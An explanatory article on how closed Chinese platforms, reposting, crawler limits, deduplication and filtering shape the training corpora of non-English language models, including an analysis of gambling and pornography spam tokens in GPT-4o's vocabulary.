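# How closed platforms and reposting shape what non-English language models learn

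## How web text becomes what a model knows

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns most of its facts during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from a very large body of text called a pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from the open web. In Chinese and several other languages, however, much good writing is inside apps that crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) cannot read, while the readable web holds many copies of the same articles, often with no author or source given. Which copies reach the corpus partly determines what a model answers in those languages, how confident it is, and whether it can name the origin of a claim.

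### Tokens, counts and probabilities

Language models process text as tokens. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide to using such models in policymaking, describes tokens as common word fragments or symbols. In Chinese, a token is often a single character or a short common word. Given some text, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

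Pretraining sets those probabilities. The software goes through the corpus and has the model predict each token from the tokens before it. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give more probability to the token that came next. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and rises steeply as p approaches zero.

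A model with unlimited capacity would keep this penalty as low as possible by reproducing the frequencies in its corpus. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, writes the ideal as a ratio of two counts:

probability of a token after a given context = (times the context occurs followed by that token) ÷ (times the context occurs)

Suppose the words "Heron Bridge opened in" occur nine times in a Chinese corpus, followed six times by 1931 and three times by 1928. If each year is one token, the ratio gives 1931 a probability of about 0.67 and 1928 about 0.33. The model's belief would then be 1931, meaning only that the model gives this answer more probability than any other. The word "belief" here implies nothing about inner experience.

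Real models follow the counts only loosely. Izzo compared the ratio with the output of Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a sample balanced by length and frequency. The two matched almost perfectly on about 20% of the sample. The best matches were mostly strings that recur many times with one fixed continuation, such as boilerplate in computer code. When a string occurred only once or twice, the models usually did not give nearly all the probability to the single continuation found in the training data. The match was also poor for some strings with more than 10,000 occurrences, because many different tokens can follow them. The ratio therefore indicates the direction in which training pushes a model's predictions, but it is a poor forecast of any particular probability.

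A corpus also contains the same fact in many wordings, which a count of identical strings misses. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) instead searched the 97 million web documents used to train a family of small open models, and counted how many contained the answer to each of a set of standard quiz questions. Models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate when 51 or more documents contained the answer as when one to five did. Models with 561 million parameters answered almost no questions correctly, however common the answer was. Questions about widely covered facts may also be easier, so frequency may not account for the whole difference.

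Contradictory statements also affect what a model learns. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) further trained four language models on short biographies of fictional people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as the university they attended. When a model was trained on only one version, its prediction grew steadily more certain from layer to layer. When a model was trained on both, its prediction became uncertain in the last few layers as probability moved onto the competing answers, which is roughly what the ratio predicts for an even split.

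### From an app to a corpus

The nine sentences about Heron Bridge could have originated as follows. Lin Yue, an amateur historian, finds a report of the opening ceremony in a county archive. She writes an article in Chinese explaining that the bridge opened in 1931, not in 1928 as its plaque says. She publishes it on her account in a popular app. The app is a closed platform, meaning an app or site whose content outside crawlers and search engines are unable or not permitted to read. Within a week, six open websites copy her article without her name or a link. Each copy is a repost, meaning a copy of a text published somewhere other than where it first appeared, with or without credit. Three other websites mention the bridge in their own words and take the 1928 date from the plaque.

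An article loses its author's name first, before any AI company is involved. It also loses most of its provenance at that point, meaning the record of who wrote it and where and when it first appeared.

The next step is the crawl. Most builders of open corpora draw the bulk of their text from Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that maintains a free archive of more than 300 billion web pages. Its October 2026 release alone holds 2.16 billion pages. A crawler like this can fetch the six reposts but not the original article in the app, and no later step can recover it. The archive records the date the crawler visited each page, which differs from the date Lin published.

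Software then extracts the main text from each page and discards menus, advertisements and code, often along with bylines and dates. *CORTEX* (2026) describes a corpus whose builders do extract such details and compares it with four widely used web corpora (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC). It finds that none of the four has a step for extracting metadata such as the publication date. Even if one of the six sites had printed Lin's name above the article, this step could still have removed it.

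A language classifier labels each document. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of more than 1,000 languages, built by setting aside the English pages, which made up about 40% of all documents. Many other corpora keep only English. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in unusual detail a model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on such a corpus. Its language filter would have removed all six copies of Lin's article.

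Filters remove spam, very short pages, garbled text and other text that scores badly on quality measures. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents and had 38.8 billion left after filtering, which included language selection. Chinese corpora go through much the same steps. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) describes one, ChineseWebText, whose builders processed noisy Common Crawl data with deduplication, language identification, filtering rules and a model that scores each text's quality.

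*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026), from the Russian search company Yandex, reports a rare direct measurement of how much useful text the crawl and the filters lose. The team retrieved web pages that helped to answer factual test questions, confirmed through training runs that adding these pages raised a model's scores, and then looked for them in its own corpus. Of these pages, 41% had never entered the raw corpus, filters had discarded another 24%, and 35% had survived. A search engine could reach all of these pages, so text missed on closed platforms would add to that loss.

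Deduplication comes next, though Penedo and colleagues run it before filtering. The software compares short runs of words to find near-duplicates, documents that share most of their text without being identical. It groups them into duplicate clusters and keeps one document from each, so only one of Lin's six reposts remains. Ettinger and colleagues keep the copy with the latest crawl date, which favours neither the earliest version nor the most complete. The choice hardly matters here because no copy in the cluster includes her name.

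After deduplication reduces the six copies of the article to one, the phrase about the bridge occurs four times in the corpus, once with 1931 and three times with 1928. The share of occurrences with 1931 falls from 0.67 to 0.25, so the plaque's incorrect date becomes the likelier answer. There is a good case for treating the six copies as one document, because they represent one person's research. But the three pages that repeat the plaque's date also rest on a single piece of evidence, and deduplication keeps all three because they are worded differently.

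Some builders, such as Penedo and colleagues, record the number of copies in each cluster and use it to decide how often to repeat the surviving document, up to ten times. In their tests on Chinese, a small model's overall benchmark score was 20.3 after language identification, 20.9 after deduplication, 22.5 after filtering and 24.3 after repeating documents in this way. Ettinger and colleagues discard the count and instead repeat documents according to topic and estimated quality. The model does not learn from either method that six websites carried the text.

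In the last step before training, builders mix web pages with books, scientific papers, code and other material. Web pages from Common Crawl make up 76% of the Olmo 3 mix, in which the best-rated pages can appear up to seven times and the worst not at all. Builders using a similar recipe could repeat a surviving copy of Lin's article or leave it out.

A model does not always learn a fact that appears in its training data. When the Alice AI Team moved its factual web pages into a much larger corpus, scores on factual questions did not rise as expected and sometimes fell. The team attributes this to each useful fact having become rarer relative to the rest of the corpus.

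Suppose the model does learn from all four pages, and a user asks when Heron Bridge opened. It may well answer 1928 with a probability near 0.75. Whether that number deserves trust depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.75, about three in four are correct. Here the probability reflects how many websites copied a plaque, not how reliable the plaque is.

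### Why the language of the text matters

Evidence on transfer between languages suggests that an English article about Heron Bridge may not help Chinese users. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English text and continued its training on Persian. In the strictest version of the experiment, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. The model could then answer in Persian only by using what it had learned in English or by guessing from loose associations. They made guessing harder by offering wrong answers close to the right one. Most facts the model had learned in English did not carry over. Facts about Iran and the Persian-speaking world hardly carried over at all, and their subjects were also far rarer in the English corpus.

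That model had only 572 million parameters, and larger ones probably share more between languages, though not everything. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) gives the example of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation whose Wikipedia article exists only in Hindi. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct founding year when asked in Hindi, but often gave a wrong one when asked in Hebrew.

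What a finished model knows also reflects the balance of languages in its corpus. On a Russian test of short factual questions, the Alice AI Team's model scored 86.5% and Nvidia's larger Nemotron 3 Super scored 72.8%. On TriviaQA, a test of English general knowledge, Nemotron led by 89.8% to 79.0%. Yandex, which developed the Alice model, also wrote the Russian test, and the two models differ in more than their training text, but a general difference in ability would not produce opposite results in the two languages.

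Each source also has more influence in a small corpus, and the extreme cases are languages with little text online. Penedo and colleagues found that 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2 get more than half their documents from websites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. Chinese as a whole is far from that extreme. But in any language, there may be very few relevant pages on a narrow subject, such as a county bridge, and a handful of reposts or one careless website can then determine the model's answer.

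### Pretraining and later tuning

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text, and later tuning turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then on about 100 billion more tokens of selected material. They tuned the result using example answers, comparisons of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which software rewards outputs that pass a check. For the 32-billion-parameter version, training the base model took about 47 days and tuning took about nine.

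Tuning strongly affects tone, format and which questions a model refuses, but it is a poor way to add missing facts. The Alice AI Team cites experiments in which models learned unfamiliar facts slowly during tuning, and intensive training on new facts could make them make things up more often. The team therefore tries to put the facts into the base model. A search tool can supply some missing facts when a user asks a question, but like a crawler, it can't access content on closed platforms.

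China's interim measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers of public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Companies can meet such rules by tuning a model to refuse or rephrase, or by filtering the text it is trained on. According to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, the builders of the Chinese corpus SkyPile filtered out "sensitive data", a label broad enough to cover both personal details and forbidden subjects. An evasive or one-sided answer from a Chinese chatbot may therefore result from tuning, from filtering, or from missing text that crawlers could not reach. Testing the base model excludes the effects of tuning, but it cannot distinguish text that was filtered out from text that was never collected.

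## What crawlers cannot reach on closed platforms

Many platforms use more than one method to keep crawlers out. A login wall stops every crawler, while a site's crawling rules may block one company's crawler and allow another's. The type of barrier therefore affects which model builders lose the text and whether any of them could recover it.

### Types of barrier

A crawler normally visits a page as an anonymous reader would, so at a login wall it receives only a sign-in form or the first few lines of the text. Chinese platforms can also be hard to join from abroad. *Fragmenting the internet*, von Carnap's analysis for the German research institute MERICS, describes platforms that ask for a mobile phone number instead of an email address, and sometimes accept only Chinese numbers. Paywalls have much the same effect as login walls. In 2023 the reporter Xiao Fang, quoted in Language Log's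 *Vignettes of quality data impoverishment in the world of PRC AI*, complained that Chinese platforms charged even for contracts and other documents.

Some posts have no web page because an app fetches them from the company's servers through a private connection and displays them only on the phone. Crawlers follow links from one web address to the next, so they never find these posts. Von Carnap gives mini programs, small applications that run only inside one larger app, as a newer example. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, consists mainly of videos, so much of its language is spoken, and a text crawler could not use that speech even if it had the files.

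Ordinary websites that restrict crawlers usually do so with robots.txt, a text file in which the operator lists which crawlers may fetch which addresses. The rules can apply to individual crawlers, such as Googlebot (Google), GPTBot (OpenAI) and CCBot (Common Crawl), or to all of them. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study of how artists can protect their work from AI crawlers, describes the file as voluntary because it does not block downloads. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite two studies in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it.

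Operators who do not want to rely on goodwill can refuse connections from known crawlers, limit how many pages one visitor may open, or set a puzzle that programs usually fail. Some Chinese sites refuse visitors from abroad. Von Carnap reports that in November 2022 a group of US lawyers complained that they could not open the website of China's Supreme People's Court from the US, Australia and several other countries. Common Crawl runs its crawler from the United States (*Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, 2024), so such a block would stop it even when the site is open to every reader in China.

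A platform can also reserve access for one search engine. In July 2024 the American discussion site Reddit blocked Bing, DuckDuckGo and other search engines but still allowed Google, which had a licensing deal reportedly worth $60 million a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reddit blocks Bing, several other search engines from indexing its platform* (2024). Similarly, Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, bought a stake in the search engine Sogou in 2013, and from 2014 Sogou offered a search of WeChat articles that its rivals did not have.

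Chinese law on unfair competition is a further obstacle. The restaurant-review site Dianping sued Baidu, China's largest search company, for displaying its users' reviews in Baidu's own services. Dianping's robots.txt had allowed Baidu to crawl the site, but the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court ruled for Dianping in 2017 and upheld damages of about 3 million yuan, because Baidu had shown so much of the reviews that people had little reason to visit Dianping. Anyone who builds a corpus from Chinese platforms therefore runs some legal risk even with pages that are open to crawlers, since permission to fetch a page does not guarantee permission to reuse its text.

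### How the Chinese platforms closed

Chinese platforms began blocking search engines long before anyone trained chatbots. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao blocked Baidu in 2008, when the two companies were competing for online shoppers. WeChat mattered more for written Chinese, because its public accounts became a main outlet for journalists, companies and amateur writers. McGregor (2021), in *Beijing may finally fix one of the biggest headaches*, reported that articles on these accounts reached 360 million people in 2020. None of the hundreds of millions of articles appeared in Baidu's results.

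A WeChat article is an ordinary web page that anyone with the link can open in a browser without an account. A crawler, however, first has to find the link on an open page. It then needs permission under WeChat's robots.txt and has to get past checks that ask suspicious visitors to prove they are human.

Tencent may not have been solely responsible for the gap in Baidu's results. McGregor could not establish whether Tencent blocked Baidu or Baidu preferred to show its own content. The media scholar Fang Kecheng argued in 2019 that Baidu was no longer the place to look for Chinese content, because it mostly returned pages from its own services. Jordan Schneider, an analyst whom McGregor quotes, blames fierce competition, which he says led all the large Chinese internet companies to keep their content to themselves.

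In 2021 the government tried to reverse this. In September an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology criticised companies for blocking links to one another, and Tencent began to unblock some links to Weibo, a service similar to Twitter. In October, according to McGregor, Bloomberg reported that Beijing would make Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, open their content to search engines. That month some WeChat articles appeared in Google and Bing. Tencent said an upgrade had left a loophole in its robots.txt, and it closed the loophole.

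The campaign seems to have changed links more than search. Von Carnap credited Beijing with making messaging between platforms easier, among other steps, but saw new divisions forming around mini programs. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* reported in August 2026 that WeChat and Douyin still did not share data with third-party developers. Tencent and ByteDance, however, hold the text from their own platforms.

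On 8 August 2024, Baidu began using the robots.txt file of Baidu Baike, its Wikipedia-like encyclopedia with nearly 30 million entries, to exclude Google's and Bing's crawlers. Earlier that day, the file had closed only part of the site to them. Jiang, who reported the change in *Baidu blocks Google, Bing from scraping content amid demand for data*, connects it with the demand for AI training data. PPC Land's *Baidu blocks Google and Bing from indexing Baike content* cites a check on 25 August that found many entries still in both search engines, which keep copies of pages for a time.

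Zhihu, a question-and-answer site with many long and expert answers, has been less consistent. According to BestHub's *Why Zhihu Forced Login and What It Means for Users*, a post on a site for developers, Zhihu began to require a login in 2020 but later let desktop visitors read whole answers without one, possibly because it was losing users. Pages open to readers may still be closed to crawlers. Chinese technology sites reported in mid-2024 that Zhihu was sending scrambled text to Google's and Bing's crawlers. Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app known abroad as RedNote, has a website too, but in 2025 visitors had to log in to search it or to read more than a small selection of posts.

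### What audits of robots.txt show

Several researchers have counted how often ordinary websites exclude AI crawlers, but few have looked closely at languages other than English. Lawenda (2026) did so in *Who sets the consent signal?*, which examined 3.4 million reachable sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national domains in October 2026. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Many of the owners whose sites opted out had probably not made that decision themselves, because the e-commerce provider Shoptet opts its customers' shops out by default. Its template alone accounts for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 70% of the Slovak ones.

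Popular sites exclude crawlers far more often than less visited ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5% of the million most visited sites in 2025 excluded CCBot and 10.6% excluded GPTBot. Among the top thousand, 25.2% excluded GPTBot. News sites exclude crawlers even more often. Lawenda cites the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*, which found that 48% of leading news sites in ten countries excluded OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of 3,668 news outlets, 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting excluded GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

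Corpora should get worse if reliable publishers withdraw and unreliable ones stay, but the evidence is mixed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of text from highly rated news outlets in FineWeb, an English corpus, fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between 2020 and 2025. They also scored samples of the corpus for educational quality and found no decline. They did not repeat either test in other languages.

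*Apertus* (2025), the paper on the Swiss open model of the same name, measures how many tokens are lost by obeying robots.txt. It removes all pages from sites that now exclude AI crawlers, including copies that Common Crawl made years before the ban. This shrank the multilingual corpus FineWeb2 from 47 trillion to 45 trillion tokens, a loss of about 4%, mostly in large European languages.

These percentages are a poor guide to closed platforms. An audit that counts websites treats WeChat as one site, however many articles it holds. The Apertus team could remove only pages that a crawler had already fetched. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took their list of popular sites from Google Chrome users, and because Chrome has limited use in mainland China, the list contains unusually few Chinese pages.

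### Chinese as a share of the web

China has about a billion internet users, nearly a fifth of the world's total. Published figures for the share of the web in Chinese are much lower, and they vary. The survey company W3Techs published the most quoted figure, 1.3%, which The Next Web repeated in August 2026. A year earlier, W3Techs' *Usage of Chinese broken down by advertising networks* (2025) gave 1.1%. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5% in mid-August 2026.

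According to OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, W3Techs starts from a list of the million most visited websites and checks which languages they use. Each site counts once, however many pages it has, and sites in several languages are hard to classify.

Common Crawl calculates each language's share by counting pages. A program labels each HTML page with up to three languages, and the statistics use the first label. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, which also uses the first label, gives 5.19% for Chinese and 45.14% for English. Other quoted figures for Chinese start at about 4.8%, and the mix of pages differs from one crawl to the next. A single site with millions of Chinese pages raises Common Crawl's figure for Chinese but hardly affects the figure from W3Techs, which counts sites, so both can be right.

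Other counts widen the range. *What languages does the web speak?*, from the data company Dataprovider, reports that roughly 10% of websites are in Chinese, perhaps because the company's crawler goes well beyond the most visited sites. *Infini-News* (2026) counts about 15.6 million Mandarin articles among the 1.357 billion in Common Crawl's separate news archive, or 1.1%. Chinese therefore makes up an even smaller share of Common Crawl's news archive than of its general web crawl.

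These figures cover only the open web, not the text on closed platforms. If 5.19% of the pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 release are Chinese, the release holds about 112 million Chinese pages, while WeChat alone had hundreds of millions of articles by 2021. This comparison is rough, and it is unfair to Common Crawl because it sets one of many releases against articles that WeChat had accumulated over years. It also counts an advertisement and a long essay as one page each.

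### Pages that have vanished

Crawlers cannot collect some Chinese text because it is no longer online. On 22 May 2024 the blogger He Jiayan wrote on WeChat that nearly everything on Chinese news portals, blogs, forums and social media from 1995 to 2005 had disappeared. Censors soon removed the post. Yuan tried some of the blogger's searches on Baidu for roughly the same years and reported the results in *As China's Internet disappears, 'we lose parts of our collective memory'*, a New York Times article. She found nothing on Alibaba's founder Jack Ma under his Chinese name, three entries on Tencent's founder Pony Ma, and nothing on Xi Jinping, who had governed two large provinces in that period.

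An empty page of Baidu results is weak evidence that the pages are gone, because Baidu may not return pages that still exist. Yuan also searched for coverage of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and noted that people who knew the names of the journalists and their newspapers could find more than she did. Official counts are better evidence that the Chinese web has shrunk. China had 5.3 million websites in 2017 and 3.9 million in 2023, a fall of about a quarter. The Chinese-language share of websites in W3Techs' survey also fell, from 4.3% in 2013 to 1.3% in 2024, although a share can fall just because other languages grow.

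Old pages cost money to maintain, and in China they are also a political risk. Batke and Edelson explain in *Service-Level Censorship* that the authorities can hold companies liable for illegal posts while leaving the definition of "illegal" vague, so a company in doubt may well delete. They give the example of official cremation statistics that contradicted the official account of Covid deaths and disappeared from government websites and social media in mid-2023. Yuan reports that many people also hide their own old posts for fear that nationalists will search for something to use against them. The surviving pages are therefore not a fair sample of what people once wrote.

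If a crawler visited a page before it disappeared, the text can still reach a model through the crawler's archive. Common Crawl's archive helps little with the decade He described, because it goes back only to 2008. The Internet Archive, an American digital library, started in 1996 and has more of the early Chinese web.

### Walls or starting addresses?

Gaps in crawling, rather than closed platforms, may explain the shortage of Chinese text in Common Crawl. A crawl begins from a list of addresses, called seeds, and follows links outward. If few seeds lead to Chinese sites, the crawler will miss pages that anyone can open. *ClueWeb22* (2022) describes how Common Crawl also ranks the addresses it discovers by how well other pages link to them. A Chinese site linked mainly from sites the crawler has never seen may therefore rank low. Common Crawl has been trying to improve its seeds in languages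 other than English since October 2024. In an early progress report, it mentioned just over 4,700 new addresses from 67 contributors.

A crawl can miss many sites even when nothing blocks it. Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the official list of all Slovak domains, and Common Crawl had recorded only 2,254 of them in its crawls of July to September 2026. Of the rest, 5,777 responded to Lawenda's own crawler, and only 2.75% of those excluded Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, in their robots.txt files. Such exclusions therefore account for a small part of what Common Crawl missed. Some of the other sites may block crawlers in ways that don't appear in robots.txt, and many are probably small or nearly empty. Yandex also found that many useful, reachable pages had never entered its raw corpus.

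*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus built from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Common Crawl supplied less than 20% of the raw material but about 60% of the finished text. Chinese and Persian were among the few languages for which the Internet Archive supplied more of the finished text than Common Crawl did. The Internet Archive therefore held a good deal of openly readable Chinese that Common Crawl lacked. The American location of Common Crawl's machines is an unlikely reason, because the Internet Archive is American too.

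The age of the crawls could still explain the difference. Most of the Internet Archive crawls date from 2012 to 2020 and most of the Common Crawl ones from 2014 to 2022, and more Chinese sites were online in the earlier years. An earlier release of the same corpus, described in *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (De Gibert, Nail and colleagues, 2024), casts some doubt on this explanation. It used three Internet Archive crawls. Most languages got the bulk of their text from the largest, WIDE16, but the main source for Chinese was WIDE17, the newest of the three and only a third the size of WIDE16. If age were decisive, the older crawls should have been richer in Chinese. A better choice of addresses to crawl would fit the pattern, but so would a large network of Chinese spam sites in WIDE17, because the comparison includes duplicate text.

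Better seed addresses would not bring in WeChat, however. Baidu had a strong commercial reason to find Chinese pages, and it still showed none of WeChat's articles. The choice of addresses probably explains much of what is missing from open Chinese sites, while content from the apps is missing because the platforms restrict access. A Chinese version of Lawenda's random sample would help measure the gap in open sites, but only the platforms' own records could show how much is missing from the apps.

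### Korea, Iran and Myanmar

Naver, South Korea's dominant search company, also hosts many of the country's blogs and discussion groups, and many of the groups show their posts only to members. Burchell and colleagues' corpus has about 39 million documents in Korean and 175 million in Polish, although South Korea has more people than Poland. Naver may be only part of the reason. Burchell and colleagues note that their software works less well for languages such as Korean and Japanese, which probably reduced how much Korean text survived cleaning.

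Persian has a large open web even though the messaging service Telegram became a major outlet for Persian news and commentary. Burchell and colleagues' corpus contains about 90 million Persian documents, more than twice the Korean total, and Yuan reports that Persian-language websites outnumber Chinese ones. Many Iranians kept using Telegram after the authorities blocked it in 2018. Its public channels are easier to reach than WeChat's accounts, because anyone can read recent posts in a browser without logging in.

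Myanmar is nearer the opposite extreme. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that for most users there, Facebook was the internet. Facebook shows most posts only to logged-in users, and its robots.txt forbids automated collection without written permission. The same corpus has about 1.4 million documents in Burmese and 10 million in Slovene, a language with about two million speakers. Facebook cannot account for all of this difference, because most people in Myanmar came online only in the 2010s, and for years many typed in Zawgyi, a non-standard way of encoding Burmese letters that language-identification software often misreads.

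## What the readable web contains instead

Even without the apps, a single Common Crawl release holds more than 100 million Chinese pages, some of which advertise gambling or pornography. Researchers can count such pages in open corpora, but most large AI companies keep their corpora secret. Many do publish their models' vocabularies, and a vocabulary contains traces of the text used to build it.

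### How a phrase becomes a token

A vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that a model can read and write. Most developers build it with byte-pair encoding, a method from data compression. The software takes a sample of text and breaks it into bytes, the small units in which computers store text (a Chinese character usually takes three). It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often and adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It then counts again, treating that pair as one unit, and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, about 200,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

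The Chinese phrase for "watch online", for example, has four characters. If the phrase appears often enough in the sample, the software joins two characters into "online" and two into "watch", then joins the two words into a single token. English phrases seldom become single tokens because the software usually splits text at spaces first, but Chinese has no spaces between words. The software numbers tokens in the order it adds them to the vocabulary, so tokens with low numbers are generally frequent strings.

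### Polluted tokens in GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new vocabulary in May 2024, and researchers soon noticed strange Chinese tokens in it. According to MIT Technology Review, quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024), more than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites. One of them means "Beijing race car betting". But the longest tokens are a biased sample. A commenter on the post pointed out that spammers often repeat long phrases, which byte-pair encoding turns into long tokens.

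In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a broader set of about 1,660 tokens, which were all of GPT-4o's tokens with more than two Chinese characters. The team, mostly from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had twelve native speakers label them. A token counted as polluted if its content was "undesirable, uncommon, or useless". When a phrase was unclear, the labellers searched for it on Google and classed it as pornography or gambling if at least three of the first five results fit that category. "Green grass", for example, was the name of a pornographic app.

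The labellers judged 773 tokens, or 46.6%, to be polluted. Gambling accounts for 459 of these and pornography for 219. The other 95 are phrases such as "free video" from video sites, references to unauthorised game servers, and odd fragments. Counting only gambling and pornography would lower the share to 41%.

To check other vocabularies, the team trained a language model on these labels and gave it Google's search results for each token.

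| Models that use the vocabulary | Polluted long Chinese tokens | Share of all long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 773 | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 6 | 5.8% |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 118 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 48 | 1.0% |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI) | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 (DeepSeek) | 17 | 0.17% |
| Gemma 1, Gemma 2 (Google) | 1 | 0.08% |
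| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0% |

The true figures for the Chinese models are probably even lower, because some of the automatically labeled phrases are harmless. DeepSeek's 17 labeled tokens include "sexual disease" and "play game". Qwen's 48 include the name of iQiYi, a mainstream video service, alongside real gambling phrases such as "sports betting".

A vocabulary can be clean even when the corpus is not. Qwen's developers started from an older OpenAI vocabulary and added common Chinese characters and words, and DeepSeek built its vocabulary from only 24 gigabytes of text. GPT-4's vocabulary had no polluted tokens, but it had hardly any long Chinese tokens at all.

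### Tokens that models cannot read

Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to explain each long Chinese token and, in a separate test, to repeat it. GPT-4o explained 88% of the ordinary tokens correctly, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, but only 44% of the polluted ones. It repeated 96% of the ordinary tokens and 54% of the polluted ones. The smaller o3-mini, which has the same vocabulary, succeeded on only about a third of the polluted tokens in each test.

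These failures can happen because a model receives each token as a number, not as the characters it contains. The model has to learn what the number stands for from its training text, and it does so badly if the token is rare there. GPT-4 Turbo repeated all of the same phrases, which its older vocabulary splits into several shorter, more familiar tokens.

The polluted tokens must have been common in the text that OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, but the model was evidently trained on them too little afterward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the spam was in the pretraining data but not in the later stages of training. They observe that a model given one polluted token tends to produce others, as if they had appeared together in its training text. OpenAI may instead have filtered most of the spam out of the pretraining corpus after building the vocabulary, which would cause similar failures.

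### Estimating the amount of spam

A token's number also gives a rough idea of how often the token occurred. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency in a large body of text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Zhang and colleagues used a more flexible version:

estimated frequency = a × (token number)^b

Because b is negative, higher numbers mean lower frequencies. To find a and b, the team built vocabularies from four open corpora with added Chinese pages and counted how often each token occurred. The formula is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so the team fitted one line through the middle of the points and two near their upper and lower edges, which give a range for each estimate. In most tests on a different corpus, the range contained the true frequency for at least 96% of polluted tokens, but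 for one corpus, Dolma, the figure was only 60% to 69%.

The team then applied the method to mC4, a multilingual corpus that Google made from Common Crawl. The method estimated that polluted phrases made up 3.13% of the Chinese text, while a direct count gave 2.14%. The estimate was almost half too high, though it had the right order of magnitude. Both figures cover only the phrases themselves, so the pages that contain them must make up a larger share. Some of those pages are otherwise normal. On one news page in mC4, a gambling phrase appeared 67 times, mostly above and below an ordinary article.

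The estimate for GPT-4o itself is much less certain. The team estimated that about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training text came from pages related to a Japanese adult-film actress, whose Chinese name is a single token, number 185,946. To test this, the team mixed such pages into an open corpus at that rate and built a new vocabulary, in which her name became token 181,497. Rates clearly above or below 0.5% gave different results. So 0.5% could have produced the token, but in a corpus with a different mix of languages and websites, another rate could produce the same number. OpenAI has not published its corpus, so outsiders cannot verify the estimate.

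Zhang and colleagues also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as the polite Chinese word for "hello". But "hello" is token 188,633, so the two have nearly the same rank and the formula gives them nearly the same frequency. Most of the reported difference seems to come from weighting each token by its length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

All estimates of this kind rest on the assumption that the text used to build the vocabulary resembles the text used to train the model. Developers often build the vocabulary from a sample, and they may clean the two sets of text differently. Language Log overlooked this distinction when it treated a count of the 100 longest tokens as evidence that spam made up 90% of GPT-4o's training text. The 46.6% figure is a share of the long tokens in the vocabulary, not of the text used to build it.

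OpenAI's next generation of models, GPT-5 and gpt-oss (whose weights are public), still used this vocabulary in August 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) also found traces of the spam in gpt-oss by analysing the table of numbers the model uses to score every token as a candidate for the next position. Miyashita was searching for glitch tokens, which tend to make a model misbehave, and the possible matches included Chinese gambling and lottery phrases. Neither study covers a model released in 2026. A developer that reuses an old vocabulary also keeps its polluted tokens, and anyone can check a newer model for them if its vocabulary is public.

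### Where the rest of the Chinese text comes from

Spam is only a small part of the Chinese text in open corpora. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports how much several websites contribute to CulturaX, an open corpus that combines five older collections of crawled text. Government sites supply 1.65% of its Chinese documents, about 41 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, while Baidu's sites supply only about 0.1%. Documents that closely match state-coordinated news text, whichever site published them, make up 1.64%.

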